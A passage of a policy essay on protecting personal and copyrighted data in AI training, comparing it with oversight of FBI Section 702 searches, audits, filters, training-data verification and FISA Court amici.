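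The guarantee is also weaker for longer documents, because it applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. The nurse's essay, at about 2,000 tokens, takes up at least two. The limit for two sequences is e⁴, or about 55, so the test that gave a false alarm for 1 per cent of models could be positive for 55 per cent of those trained on the essay. If the magazine's reprint adds two more sequences, the calculated limit is far above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing in this example. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. The formal guarantee therefore guarantees nothing for a complete novel, although the tests for memorisation are still encouraging.

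An agency would have to protect each person rather than each sequence. The sister may appear in hundreds of her brother's emails, so the agency would need to treat those emails as a single record, which would require more noise or a much larger dataset. But it would only need to apply the method during fine-tuning, because that is when the protected data enters the model. Such a guarantee would support Feldman's safe harbour much better than a failed attempt at extraction would.

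### Filters and unlearning

A developer that has already trained its model can filter what the model produces. This is like masking names in an intelligence report, where the information is kept but the reader doesn't see it. Filters have some effect, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to them. Feldman cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal signals and reduced leaks of personal information to zero, while the model lost less than 1 per cent of its usefulness.

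Such results apply to the kinds of leak the researchers tested. In 2023 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training text, and still got the model to reproduce that text with small changes. A filter that looks for particular works also needs a copy or a digital fingerprint of each one, so the developer must keep some record of what it wants to suppress. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

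Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model's weights. The exact method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, so one person's objection could require repeating months of work for a frontier model.

Subtracting the essay's contribution would take much less computation, but that contribution is not separate from the effects of the rest of training. If the model learned from the essay at step 500, the software calculated the adjustment at step 501 from slightly different weights than it would have otherwise, and the difference carried through every later step. Undoing the adjustment at step 500 would leave those later effects in place.

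Approximate unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further, for example by increasing its error on the unwanted text while preserving its performance on everything else. Developers then check whether it can still reproduce the text. A model that passes may only have stopped producing the text under ordinary conditions. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods and found that those designed to preserve general performance left models with about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

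Liu and colleagues observed something similar with ordinary safety training. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books and the version trained to act as an assistant hardly did, but fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's work restored most of the lost ability. The safety training had made the text harder to extract without erasing it.

A developer can prepare for exact deletion. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting a record would require retraining only one model. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a general-purpose system, so the approach suits an agency's fine-tuning better than a developer's pre-training. Regulators have sometimes ordered a company to destroy the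 whole model instead.

### Whether the weights contain the data

The law can restrict keeping and copying a model if its weights contain personal data or copyrighted works. Otherwise, it can restrict only the training and the model's output. Developers have long held that weights don't contain such material. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Google also denies, in a footnote to its VaultGemma report, that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy.

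In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through questions, is insignificant, considering all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Data protection law does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more lenient position a few months earlier, arguing that language models do not store personal data at all.

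Courts have reached different results on copyright. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from ChatGPT's output of the lyrics in its answers. OpenAI had appealed by January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

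The same court went further in 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates music. It compared the model's weights to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discard some information but still count as copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The English ruling came a week before the first German one. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of the agency Getty's photographs. She concluded that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). Both sides had agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the photographs, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The judge never had to weigh evidence of memorisation like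 that in Munich, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal because the point was new and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the issue is whether an article must store a copy of a work to be an "infringing copy". The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, but a ruling will leave much unresolved, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. Even if Getty wins, the judges may not decide whether a model that has memorised a work contains it.

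American courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) think courts applying current law will most likely find a copy only if a user can extract the work without much difficulty, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. If a model does contain a copy, downloading its weights to another computer makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the work, though fair use might excuse that. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases but had no clients when the article appeared.

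The board's opinion, Lemley and Cooper's prediction and the American agencies' guidance on buying models all make the answer depend partly on how easily someone could extract the data, but they set very different thresholds. A book that takes thousands of attempts to extract might not count as a copy in an American court, but a European regulator could still find that a model is not anonymous if someone could obtain a person's medical history with the same effort. An American agency could buy either model without "collecting" anything, as long as it did not intend to extract the data.

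A person harmed by a model's answer may not need to settle any of this. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model. But liability for answers gives a developer much more reason to improve its filters than to collect less data or limit what its model memorises.

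### What "necessary" can mean

The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. If a developer's purpose is to build the most capable model it can, the rule hardly restrains the developer, since almost any extra text may help a little.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to make "necessary" measurable. In 2020 Asia Biega and colleagues proposed that a system should use the least data it needs to perform about as well as it would with all the data available. They tested this on recommendation systems and found that using less data often lowered average quality only slightly, although some users got noticeably worse recommendations than others. In 2022 Divya Shanmugam and colleagues proposed that developers use the data they already have to predict how much more data would help, and stop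 collecting when the expected gain falls below a set threshold.

The formula that Epoch AI's researchers corrected can illustrate such a rule. Going from one trillion tokens to two lowers the average prediction error by 0.019, and the next three doublings lower it by about 0.015, 0.011 and 0.009. If a developer had to stop when the next doubling would lower the error by less than 0.01, it would stop at eight trillion tokens. With a threshold of 0.005, it could continue to 64 trillion. A regulator would have to choose the threshold, because the formula can't determine how much improvement justifies using more people's data.

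Using less data does not always make the people in it safer. In 2024 Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues found that cutting datasets down to what a task required did not reliably prevent attackers from identifying people or reconstructing their data. For language models, using less data can even conflict with protecting people. Morris and colleagues found that a model of fixed size memorises less once its dataset exceeds its capacity. Differential privacy also works better with very large batches. A limit on the number of tokens might therefore produce a model that is trained on fewer people's writing but memorises more of it.

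Under a narrower version of the principle, developers would have to show what each source of personal data adds to a stated purpose, and whether a less identifying version would do. They can test this by training two small models, one with the source and one without it, or one with the real names and one with invented ones, and comparing the results. Meta ran a test of this kind when it downloaded LibGen to see whether pirated books improved its model. A company building a programming assistant would probably find that it gained little from users' conversations about their health, and would have no good reason to keep them. The same conversations might measurably improve a general-purpose assistant's medical answers, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the improvement was worth the intrusion.

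## Audits, search logs and inspectors

Rules on how staff may use or search data work only if somebody notices when staff break them. Audits can help with this because they examine records of what staff did. Approval in advance can't ensure that violations are noticed, because the judge or manager sees only the plan.

Suppose an FBI agent searches Section 702 data for the email address of the shipping clerk's sister in Chicago. For an audit to work, the rules must make such a search subject to review. The computer has to log the search term, the date and the agent's name, and the agent has to write down why the search is likely to find foreign intelligence. Later an auditor selects the entry, compares the reason with the legal standard, and reports any violation to someone who can act on it, for example by suspending the agent's access. Each step depends on the ones before it, because an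 auditor can't assess a reason that nobody recorded or find a search that the system didn't log.

Auditors often read only a sample of searches, which is more likely to reveal habitual misuse than isolated abuses. If they read a random 5 per cent, an agent who makes ten improper searches has about a 60 per cent chance of escaping notice, while an office that makes a hundred has a chance of less than 1 per cent. The Justice Department's audits used to cover searches less evenly than a random sample would. Its lawyers visited selected FBI field offices and generally read 90 days of searches, and some smaller offices went four years between audits.

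### Violations and reforms at the FBI

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress required, traces how the problem developed. In the first years after 2008, reviewers found no significant violations. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, often by staff who fundamentally misunderstood the standard. Batch jobs, which run many search terms in one action under a single justification, multiplied the errors. In 2018 the FISA Court held that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

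The FBI responded in 2019 by making staff record a reason for searching for an American, and the Attorney General ordered a new internal audit office in 2020. The improper searches continued, and in 2022 the court called the violations "persistent and widespread". An encyclopaedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, puts the number of violations between 2020 and early 2022 at more than 278,000. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists people whom FBI staff searched for without good grounds, including protesters from across the political spectrum, 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

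Many violations resulted from a default setting. Agents often search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 the system included Section 702 data unless they remembered to exclude it. The FBI then reversed the setting, so agents had to opt in. Its searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, a drop of 93 per cent. The new default was not the only cause. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explains in a footnote that almost all the searches in the first half came from a few large batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI had also begun to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more.

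In 2022 the FBI began requiring annual training for anyone who runs or approves searches, and advance approval for searches about political, religious and media figures. In 2023 it extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of searches, and made staff write their reasons before searching for an American. Previously they could search first and give a reason before reading the messages. In April 2024 Congress put most of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. The FBI let only lawyers give this approval. Its leaders later considered letting supervisors approve some searches too, but told DOJ OIG they had decided against it for now.

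The single reform with the best evidence is having lawyers approve every batch of searches. Between 2019 and 2021, Justice Department lawyers found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs. Since the approvals began in September 2023, they have found only a few, even though the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

Anyone involved in a violation now immediately loses access to raw FISA data while the FBI reviews the case, according to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). Penalties escalate for repeated negligence, and managers' bonuses and promotion prospects depend partly on their office's record.

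In the first year of the new law, 98.66 per cent of the searches for Americans followed all the rules, and 99.3 per cent met the main legal standard. Most of the errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. These rates are more reliable than earlier ones because the auditors read every search that the FBI had labelled as being about an American. The earlier rates came from samples, which one person's mistakes could skew. From December 2023 to May 2024, the error rate for all FBI searches was 5.29 per cent, but it would have been 1.61 per cent without one analyst who misunderstood the rules.

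### What the counts measure

The government publishes the number of American search terms each year, along with the number of foreigners it targets.

| Year | FBI terms | NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre terms | Section 702 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

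The FBI column counts each search term once a year, so if agents search for the sister's address fifty times in a year, they add one to the total. A term can also identify an American company or a piece of infrastructure. ODNI introduced this method in 2023. The older method, which counted repeated searches, gave 204,090 for 2022, so the change alone made that year's total about 40 per cent smaller. The four FBI figures in the table all use the new method, so they can be compared with one another but not with the millions of searches in 2021.

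The FBI's reporting year runs from 1 December to 30 November. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives the last two totals as figures for single months, December 2024 and November 2025, but each covers a full year.

Part of the increase in 2025 came from criminal cases. ODNI counted 1,081 searches for material that prosecutors might have to disclose to defendants, up from 113 the year before. Some of these searches may have repeated the same term.

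Nobody has systematically studied why the FBI's total fell so far after 2022. Justice Department officials suggested to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the forms and approvals deter agents, that frequent audits tire them, and that they fear punishment for simple mistakes. Several officials worry that agents are failing to run searches that might reveal a threat. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the concern is reasonable, because punishing improper searches while ignoring missed ones will discourage proper searches too.

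Officials also reported signs that some agents read through stored messages by hand instead of searching them. If so, the log would show fewer searches even though agents were reading as many Americans' messages as before, or more.

Meanwhile, the agencies' collection grew from 129,080 targets in 2017 to 2.7 times that number in 2025. The FBI receives the communications of about 3 per cent of targets: 3.2 per cent in 2022, or roughly 7,900 targets, and 3.02 per cent in 2025, or roughly 10,600. It therefore used about 15 American search terms for each of those targets in 2022 and 0.7 in 2025. That is a real change in how the FBI treats the data it holds, but the reforms to searching did not slow the growth in collection.

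The other agencies' use of search terms linked to Americans rose by about 65 per cent between 2022 and 2025 and has exceeded the FBI's since 2024. ODNI attributes most of the increase to the NSA's work on terrorism and on cyber threats to infrastructure.

### A search that left no record

From 2014, one of the FBI's main databases had a "participants filter". An agent who had searched for the Lisbon clerk's address could open a list of everyone who had exchanged messages with him, see how often each person appeared, and select the clerk's sister to display her messages. The agent had in effect searched for an American, but the software treated the selection as sorting results. It did not require a reason or approval, and it kept no record.

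Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024, four months after Congress had ordered them to audit every search for an American. In February 2025 they decided that using it counted as a separate search. The FBI switched it off that month and later restored a version that logs each use and prompts for the usual approval. The FBI can't reconstruct how often its staff used the old version.

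The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks the damage to privacy was probably minimal. The filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned, so an agent could have found the sister's emails by scrolling. The Brennan Center replies that the reported number of searches for 2024 is incomplete, and that nobody can accept the compliance rate as reported because auditors never saw the filtered searches.

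The board is right about access to the messages, but it overlooks much of the reason for special rules about Americans. Those rules apply when an agent singles out an American, even if the agency already holds the messages. If the clerk had sent 20,000 emails, an agent scrolling through them might never have noticed the clerk's sister, but the filter could show all her messages at once. The inspector general reports that the Justice Department found no sign that agents had used the filter improperly, but that is weak evidence without a log.

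A similar problem seems to have led to the FISA Court's ruling of 17 March 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, the judge approved another year of surveillance but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. *The New York Times* reported that the agencies would have to redesign the tools, because filtering a foreign target's messages to show only those of one American counts as a search for that American. Nextgov/FCW did not independently confirm this, but it obtained government talking points that acknowledged the court had found possible "deficiencies" in certain technical capabilities. The government had until 16 April to correct them or appeal.

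The Brennan Center infers from the press reports that unrecorded searches continued at the FBI after it switched off the first filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. It also infers that the 2025 figures for the FBI, NSA and CIA are incomplete too. This may be right, but only the ruling could show how the tools worked and how often staff used them.

The government has still not released the ruling, although the legal deadline passed in September. Senator Wyden's office says the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for publication by 15 May. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) wrote that the ruling describes "serious abuses" and directed them to a classified summary.

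The failure began with the definition of a search. The lawyers could read every entry in the log and find a compliance rate near 99 per cent without learning anything about the filter. They discovered the filter by visiting an office and seeing how people worked.

### Inspectors and the people who can remove them

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI had carried out all the search reforms Congress required and no longer seemed to be making improper searches on a wide scale. It declined to say that the problem was over, because it had examined only one year. It did not judge individual searches itself, but relied on the department's lawyers who audit them, interviews with 26 people and internal documents. Its report is therefore evidence that the reforms exist and that the auditors find fewer violations, but it did not independently check the auditors'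 decisions.

The inspector general was more critical of the FBI's internal audit office. The office had never filled all its posts and usually had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would become part of its Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. Seven FBI auditors were reading every search for an American, and so were the Justice Department's lawyers. The inspector general wanted the lawyers to continue and the FBI's auditors to check what the lawyers did not cover.

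Other parts of the FBI get much less attention. Congress's audit agency examined "assessments", which are inquiries the FBI can open without evidence of a crime (GAO, 2026). The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years.

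An inspector general works inside the department it inspects, which gives it access to secret files but also makes it vulnerable to the department's political leaders. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, but the review of the FBI still lacked an interview with Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, whose approval agents needed for some of the most sensitive searches. Bongino declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general chose not to compel him, mainly because he had been in the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

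The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is meant to provide an outside view. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, one of them just before her term ended, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The other two Democrats sued. A district judge found their removal unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while the case continued.

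The board's staff kept working and published their latest study of Section 702 in April 2026, days before the law was due to expire. A full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the finished study, and Williams is the only member it names. In the board's 2023 report on the same programme, the majority wanted a court to approve access to the results of searches for Americans, and the minority sharply disagreed. The 2026 study is careful and detailed, and it includes the footnote that weakens one of the FBI's most impressive statistics, but it contains no member's dissent from the judgement that the filter did little harm.

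### Compliance and the decision to collect

An agency can spend thousands of hours on audits without examining the most important decision, which is whether to carry out an activity at all. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, makes this argument in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). She describes a system of detailed legal rules, some court enforcement, and powerful lawyers and compliance staff. Under this system, activities are reviewed for whether they are lawful, but seldom for whether they are worthwhile or whether the agency could do with less. Those questions matter because people's interest in privacy extends well beyond their legal rights. Schlanger argues that the attention to law crowds out these policy questions, and that a good compliance record makes surveillance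 look more legitimate, which makes it harder to reform.

The record since then largely supports her. The FBI, the Justice Department and Congress spent years deciding who must approve a search, when the agent must write down a reason and whether using a filter counts as a search. Over the same period, the number of targets rose in every year but one, and the agencies could report near-perfect compliance with the rules for choosing them. No auditor had the task of judging whether the agencies needed 349,823 targets or could have managed with 250,000.

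The end of "about" collection in 2017 is a partial exception. The NSA did collect less, but because of trouble with the search rules, not because anyone had weighed the intelligence against the intrusion. Schlanger proposed strengthening the agencies' internal offices that argue for civil liberties as a matter of policy. These offices depend on the head of the agency for influence, so they are probably easier to ignore than a court.

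### What an auditor could check at a developer

A frontier developer would log each source it added to a training run. The log could be a manifest that lists every file with its origin, the date it was copied, the licence or other legal basis, the filters applied and the models trained on it. Each entry would also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which would change if anyone altered a single character of the file. If an entry took up 200 bytes, a manifest for ten billion documents would fill about two terabytes, a small amount for a company that already stores the documents.

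A developer could give a regulator one hash of the manifest before training begins. It could then keep the list confidential but could not change it later without detection. An auditor could pick entries at random and ask for the file, the contract and the reason for using it. Somebody checking whether the nurse's essay on night shifts was used could search for its text. Searching by the file's hash alone would miss the magazine's reprint, because its different layout gives it a different hash.

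A manifest that copied existing licence labels would often be wrong, even if it were complete and could not be altered. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where datasets come from, examined more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong.

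A manifest also doesn't show what a developer left out of it. A developer that trained on a pirated library and did not list it would pass every check on the listed files, much as the FBI passed audits that never covered the filter. An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the manifest to find omissions.

The model itself may provide evidence of what it was trained on. A membership-inference test estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. If the model predicts the nurse's essay much better than comparable essays, it may have been trained on that essay. But the essay might also be written in a predictable style, or the model might have been trained on another article that quotes it.

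In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using language models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. Most of the tests did barely better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on each text only a few times, and texts inside and outside the training set overlap heavily. Some earlier tests had looked successful because the texts from outside the training set were newer, so the tests were detecting dates. Jamie Hayes and colleagues got better results in 2025 by training many comparison models. Even then, in realistic conditions, the test ranked a training text above one from outside the training set less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

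Error rates matter even more when an auditor tests many documents. Suppose an auditor tests a million documents, and the developer trained on 10,000 of them. If the test detects 5 per cent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 500 documents correctly and 9,900 wrongly. The auditor might use that result to decide where to look, but could not fairly punish anyone based on it.

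Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the false-alarm rate is also usually unknowable, because measuring it would require training the same model again without the disputed document. They recommend planting evidence in advance. The nurse could generate 1,000 random sentences, publish one on her website and keep the others secret. A model that had not trained on the published sentence would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting it better than all the others. The test is sound, but a single sentence on one website would probably affect the model too little to detect. When Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried a similar method in 2024, they had to repeat a sequence of about 100 tokens a thousand times in a document to get a usable signal. A developer that removes duplicates might delete the repeats. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is much stronger evidence,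 but this doesn't happen with most texts.

A more thorough approach is to check the training process. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud propose that the developer hand over a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier repeats the training for a random sample of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones, apart from small differences between machines. Repeating 5 per cent of the intervals would take about 5 per cent as much computing power as the original run. The verifier also tests whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data used just before it was saved, because models memorise recent data best. If the developer lists data it did not use, this effect will be missing for that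 data.

The method caught many kinds of cheating in tests on small language models. It has difficulty detecting a small amount of undeclared data, which is a serious weakness when an auditor is looking for one book or one hospital's records. The developer must also show an outsider its data, code and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. And a correct transcript would prove only which data the developer used, not that it had the right to use it.

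So far, lawsuits have opened more training data to outsiders than any technical protocol. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed on terms for inspecting its data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. That November, lawyers for *The New York Times* told a court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's datasets, and that the company's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a system change that the newspaper had requested. The evidence about Meta's use of LibGen also came out through a lawsuit.

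A court can order a company to produce files and punish it for refusing, so litigants have more power than any voluntary auditor. But they look for their own works, usually years after training, and much of what they find stays under seal. The nurse could not afford 150 hours of experts to find one essay. A public inspector could search once on behalf of everyone. European data protection regulators can already enter a company's premises and demand access to the personal data it holds, although they would need many more technical staff to inspect a frontier dataset.

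### Evaluators inside the companies

Two frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

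It is unclear whether either arrangement includes access to training data. Access like an employee's could include it, but many employees of a large developer do not need to see the raw datasets. OpenAI's assessors can examine only what their agreements cover. All four organisations specialise in how models behave and work internally, so even an evaluator who could open the data would be more likely to look for the cause of a dangerous ability than to ask whether the nurse had consented.

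The comparison with bank examiners also goes too far. Bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't end the examination, whereas METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. An embedded auditor of training data would need the complete manifest, the underlying files and contracts, and freedom to talk to the engineers who choose the data. Talking to the engineers matters because the FBI's filter came to light through a visit, not the log. The auditor would also need a legal right to stay after finding something the company didn't like.

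## Advocates appointed to argue against collection

Audits take place after collection, and a judge who rules beforehand usually hears only from the agency that wants the data. Several countries have tried to fix this one-sidedness by letting a lawyer read the secret papers and argue against the government. In the FISA Court, this lawyer is called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), or amicus.

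### How a one-sided hearing misleads a careful judge

Police also apply for ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but a defendant can often challenge the warrant later in open court, and the officers know that. Targets of intelligence surveillance seldom learn of it, so usually nobody challenges the application on their behalf.

Careful reading can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the odds that a man is a spy start at 1 to 100, and the agency has twenty pieces of evidence. Twelve of them each double the odds, and eight each halve them. Together they multiply the odds by 2^4, or 16, which makes the probability about 14 per cent. The twelve incriminating pieces alone multiply the odds by 2^12, or 4,096, which makes it about 98 per cent. A judge who sees only those twelve will therefore be almost certain that the man is a spy, even if the judge reasons perfectly. The judge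 may suspect that something is missing but can't know how much to allow for it.

Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges approved the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and ten more in the three renewals. The FBI had relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had funded. In January 2017 FBI staff interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports. In the last two renewals, the FBI told the judges that the source had been truthful and cooperative but left out the contradictions. It also left out Page's statement to an informant that he had never met Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, with whom he was supposedly conspiring.

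In 2017 an FBI lawyer altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a source for another American agency, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents on the case had deliberately misled the court, but he received no satisfactory explanation for their errors. The Justice Department eventually conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two orders.

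No amicus took part in any of the four applications. The law did not require one, because the applications depended on facts about Page and raised no new question of law.

### The amicus system

Congress created the system in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, after journalists exposed the bulk collection of call records. The FISA Court had approved that programme after hearing only the government. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told senators that three ordinary federal courts later ruled it unlawful. She considers this evidence that one-sided hearings produce mistakes. But hearing both sides doesn't guarantee a different answer. A federal trial judge in New York heard both and upheld the programme in 2013, before an appeals court overruled him.

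Govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the presiding judges of the FISA Court and its appeal court, the Court of Review, to designate at least five people who qualify for access to classified information. They may be experts in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. The FISA Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists six lawyers and four technologists. Most work for law firms or security companies, one is a law professor, and none works for a civil liberties group.

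The court must appoint an amicus when a case involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. The amicus can read the application, relevant precedents and anything else the court considers relevant to the task. But the government does not have to give the amicus privileged material, and the judges may talk to the government without the amicus present.

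An amicus has no client. In a case about emails like those of the shipping clerk's sister in Chicago, the amicus could argue for people in her position but could not ask her anything, and she would not know the case existed.

An amicus also has no right of appeal. The government can appeal if the court refuses an application, but an approval is reviewed only if the court refers a legal question to the Court of Review. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress can't easily change this, because the Constitution requires anyone who appeals to have suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and an amicus has suffered none. Congress could instead let the Court of Review take up decisions on its own initiative, and let amici suggest which ones.

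The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish each year how many times the court appointed an amicus, the names of those appointed, and how many times the court found an appointment inappropriate. Published rulings and orders show that the court decided at least four proceedings with amici between September 2024 and March 2025. Three concerned Section 702 and the fourth concerned an individual application. The court decides hundreds of individual applications a year, so it still decides almost all of them without an amicus.

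### The changes of 2024

In April 2024 Congress required the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviews Section 702 certifications or procedures, including in the annual review, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the court appointed amici for every such submission from then through the 2025 round.

The same law limits amici to the specific issues that the court identifies. For Section 702 reviews, it also requires the court, as far as practicable, to choose somebody with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. Goitein objects to both changes. She argues that an amicus is useful largely for raising points the judge has not thought of, and that few people learn about intelligence collection without having worked for the government.

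The first objection is stronger. A judge who has to list the issues in advance will tend to list those the government's papers already reveal. If the papers omit a problem, the amicus may have no authority to raise it.

Congress also responded to the kind of failure seen in the Page case. The presiding judge must now designate at least one lawyer to review each application to monitor an individual American. The lawyer must assess the evidence in writing, identify weaknesses, and recommend approval, refusal or changes. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face at least suspension without pay. Such a lawyer might well have asked the FBI how much Steele's main source had confirmed, but would have had no explicit right to search the FBI's files, which held the most damaging facts about the Page applications.

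Senators Mike Lee and Peter Welch have proposed an amendment that would bring amici into more cases, such as those involving political candidates, religious groups or the media. It would also give amici access to evidence in the target's favour and let them ask the court to refer questions for appeal. The Senate approved an earlier version by 77 votes to 19 in 2020, but the bill containing it failed. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* that, in November 2026, supporters of Section 702 were rushing to renew the expired law. A quick renewal would leave little time to debate such changes.

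Senior members of Congress may now also attend the court's hearings and send staff. But the Justice Department's rules forbid staff to take notes and limit what they may tell colleagues, so they cannot substitute for an advocate.

### What the advocates changed

In 2015 the court asked Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, about the FBI's practice of searching Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. She argued that the practice went far beyond the purpose for which the data was collected. The judge disagreed and approved the FBI's rules, but ordered the government to report cases in which such a search led staff to read an American's messages. In 2024 Congress banned most searches of this kind.

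Jeffress and two other amici had more success in 2018. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) describes their proposal that FBI staff write down why they expected a search for an American to find intelligence or evidence of a crime before reading the messages it returned. The government objected to the administrative burden, but the court sided with the amici and held that the FBI's rules were unlawful without such a safeguard. The government appealed and lost. The Court of Review held that the FBI had to record which search terms referred to Americans, but did not rule on whether staff also had to write down their reasons.

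The FBI nevertheless began requiring written reasons in 2019, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Improper searches continued, but auditors could now check the reasons given.

The 2018 amici also persuaded the court that the new limit on "about" collection applied to messages from email companies as well as those taken from internet cables. The government had argued that Congress meant to limit only collection from the cables. The amici also argued that some targeting rules might still allow such collection, but the court found the safeguards adequate, though it asked the government for more information.

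In July 2024 the court asked its amici two questions. The first was whether Congress's new ban on crime-only searches covered data collected under certifications the government had submitted before 2024. The second was whether the NSA's new rules for travel vetting, in which it checks foreigners who want to enter the United States against Section 702 data, complied with the minimisation requirements and the Fourth Amendment.

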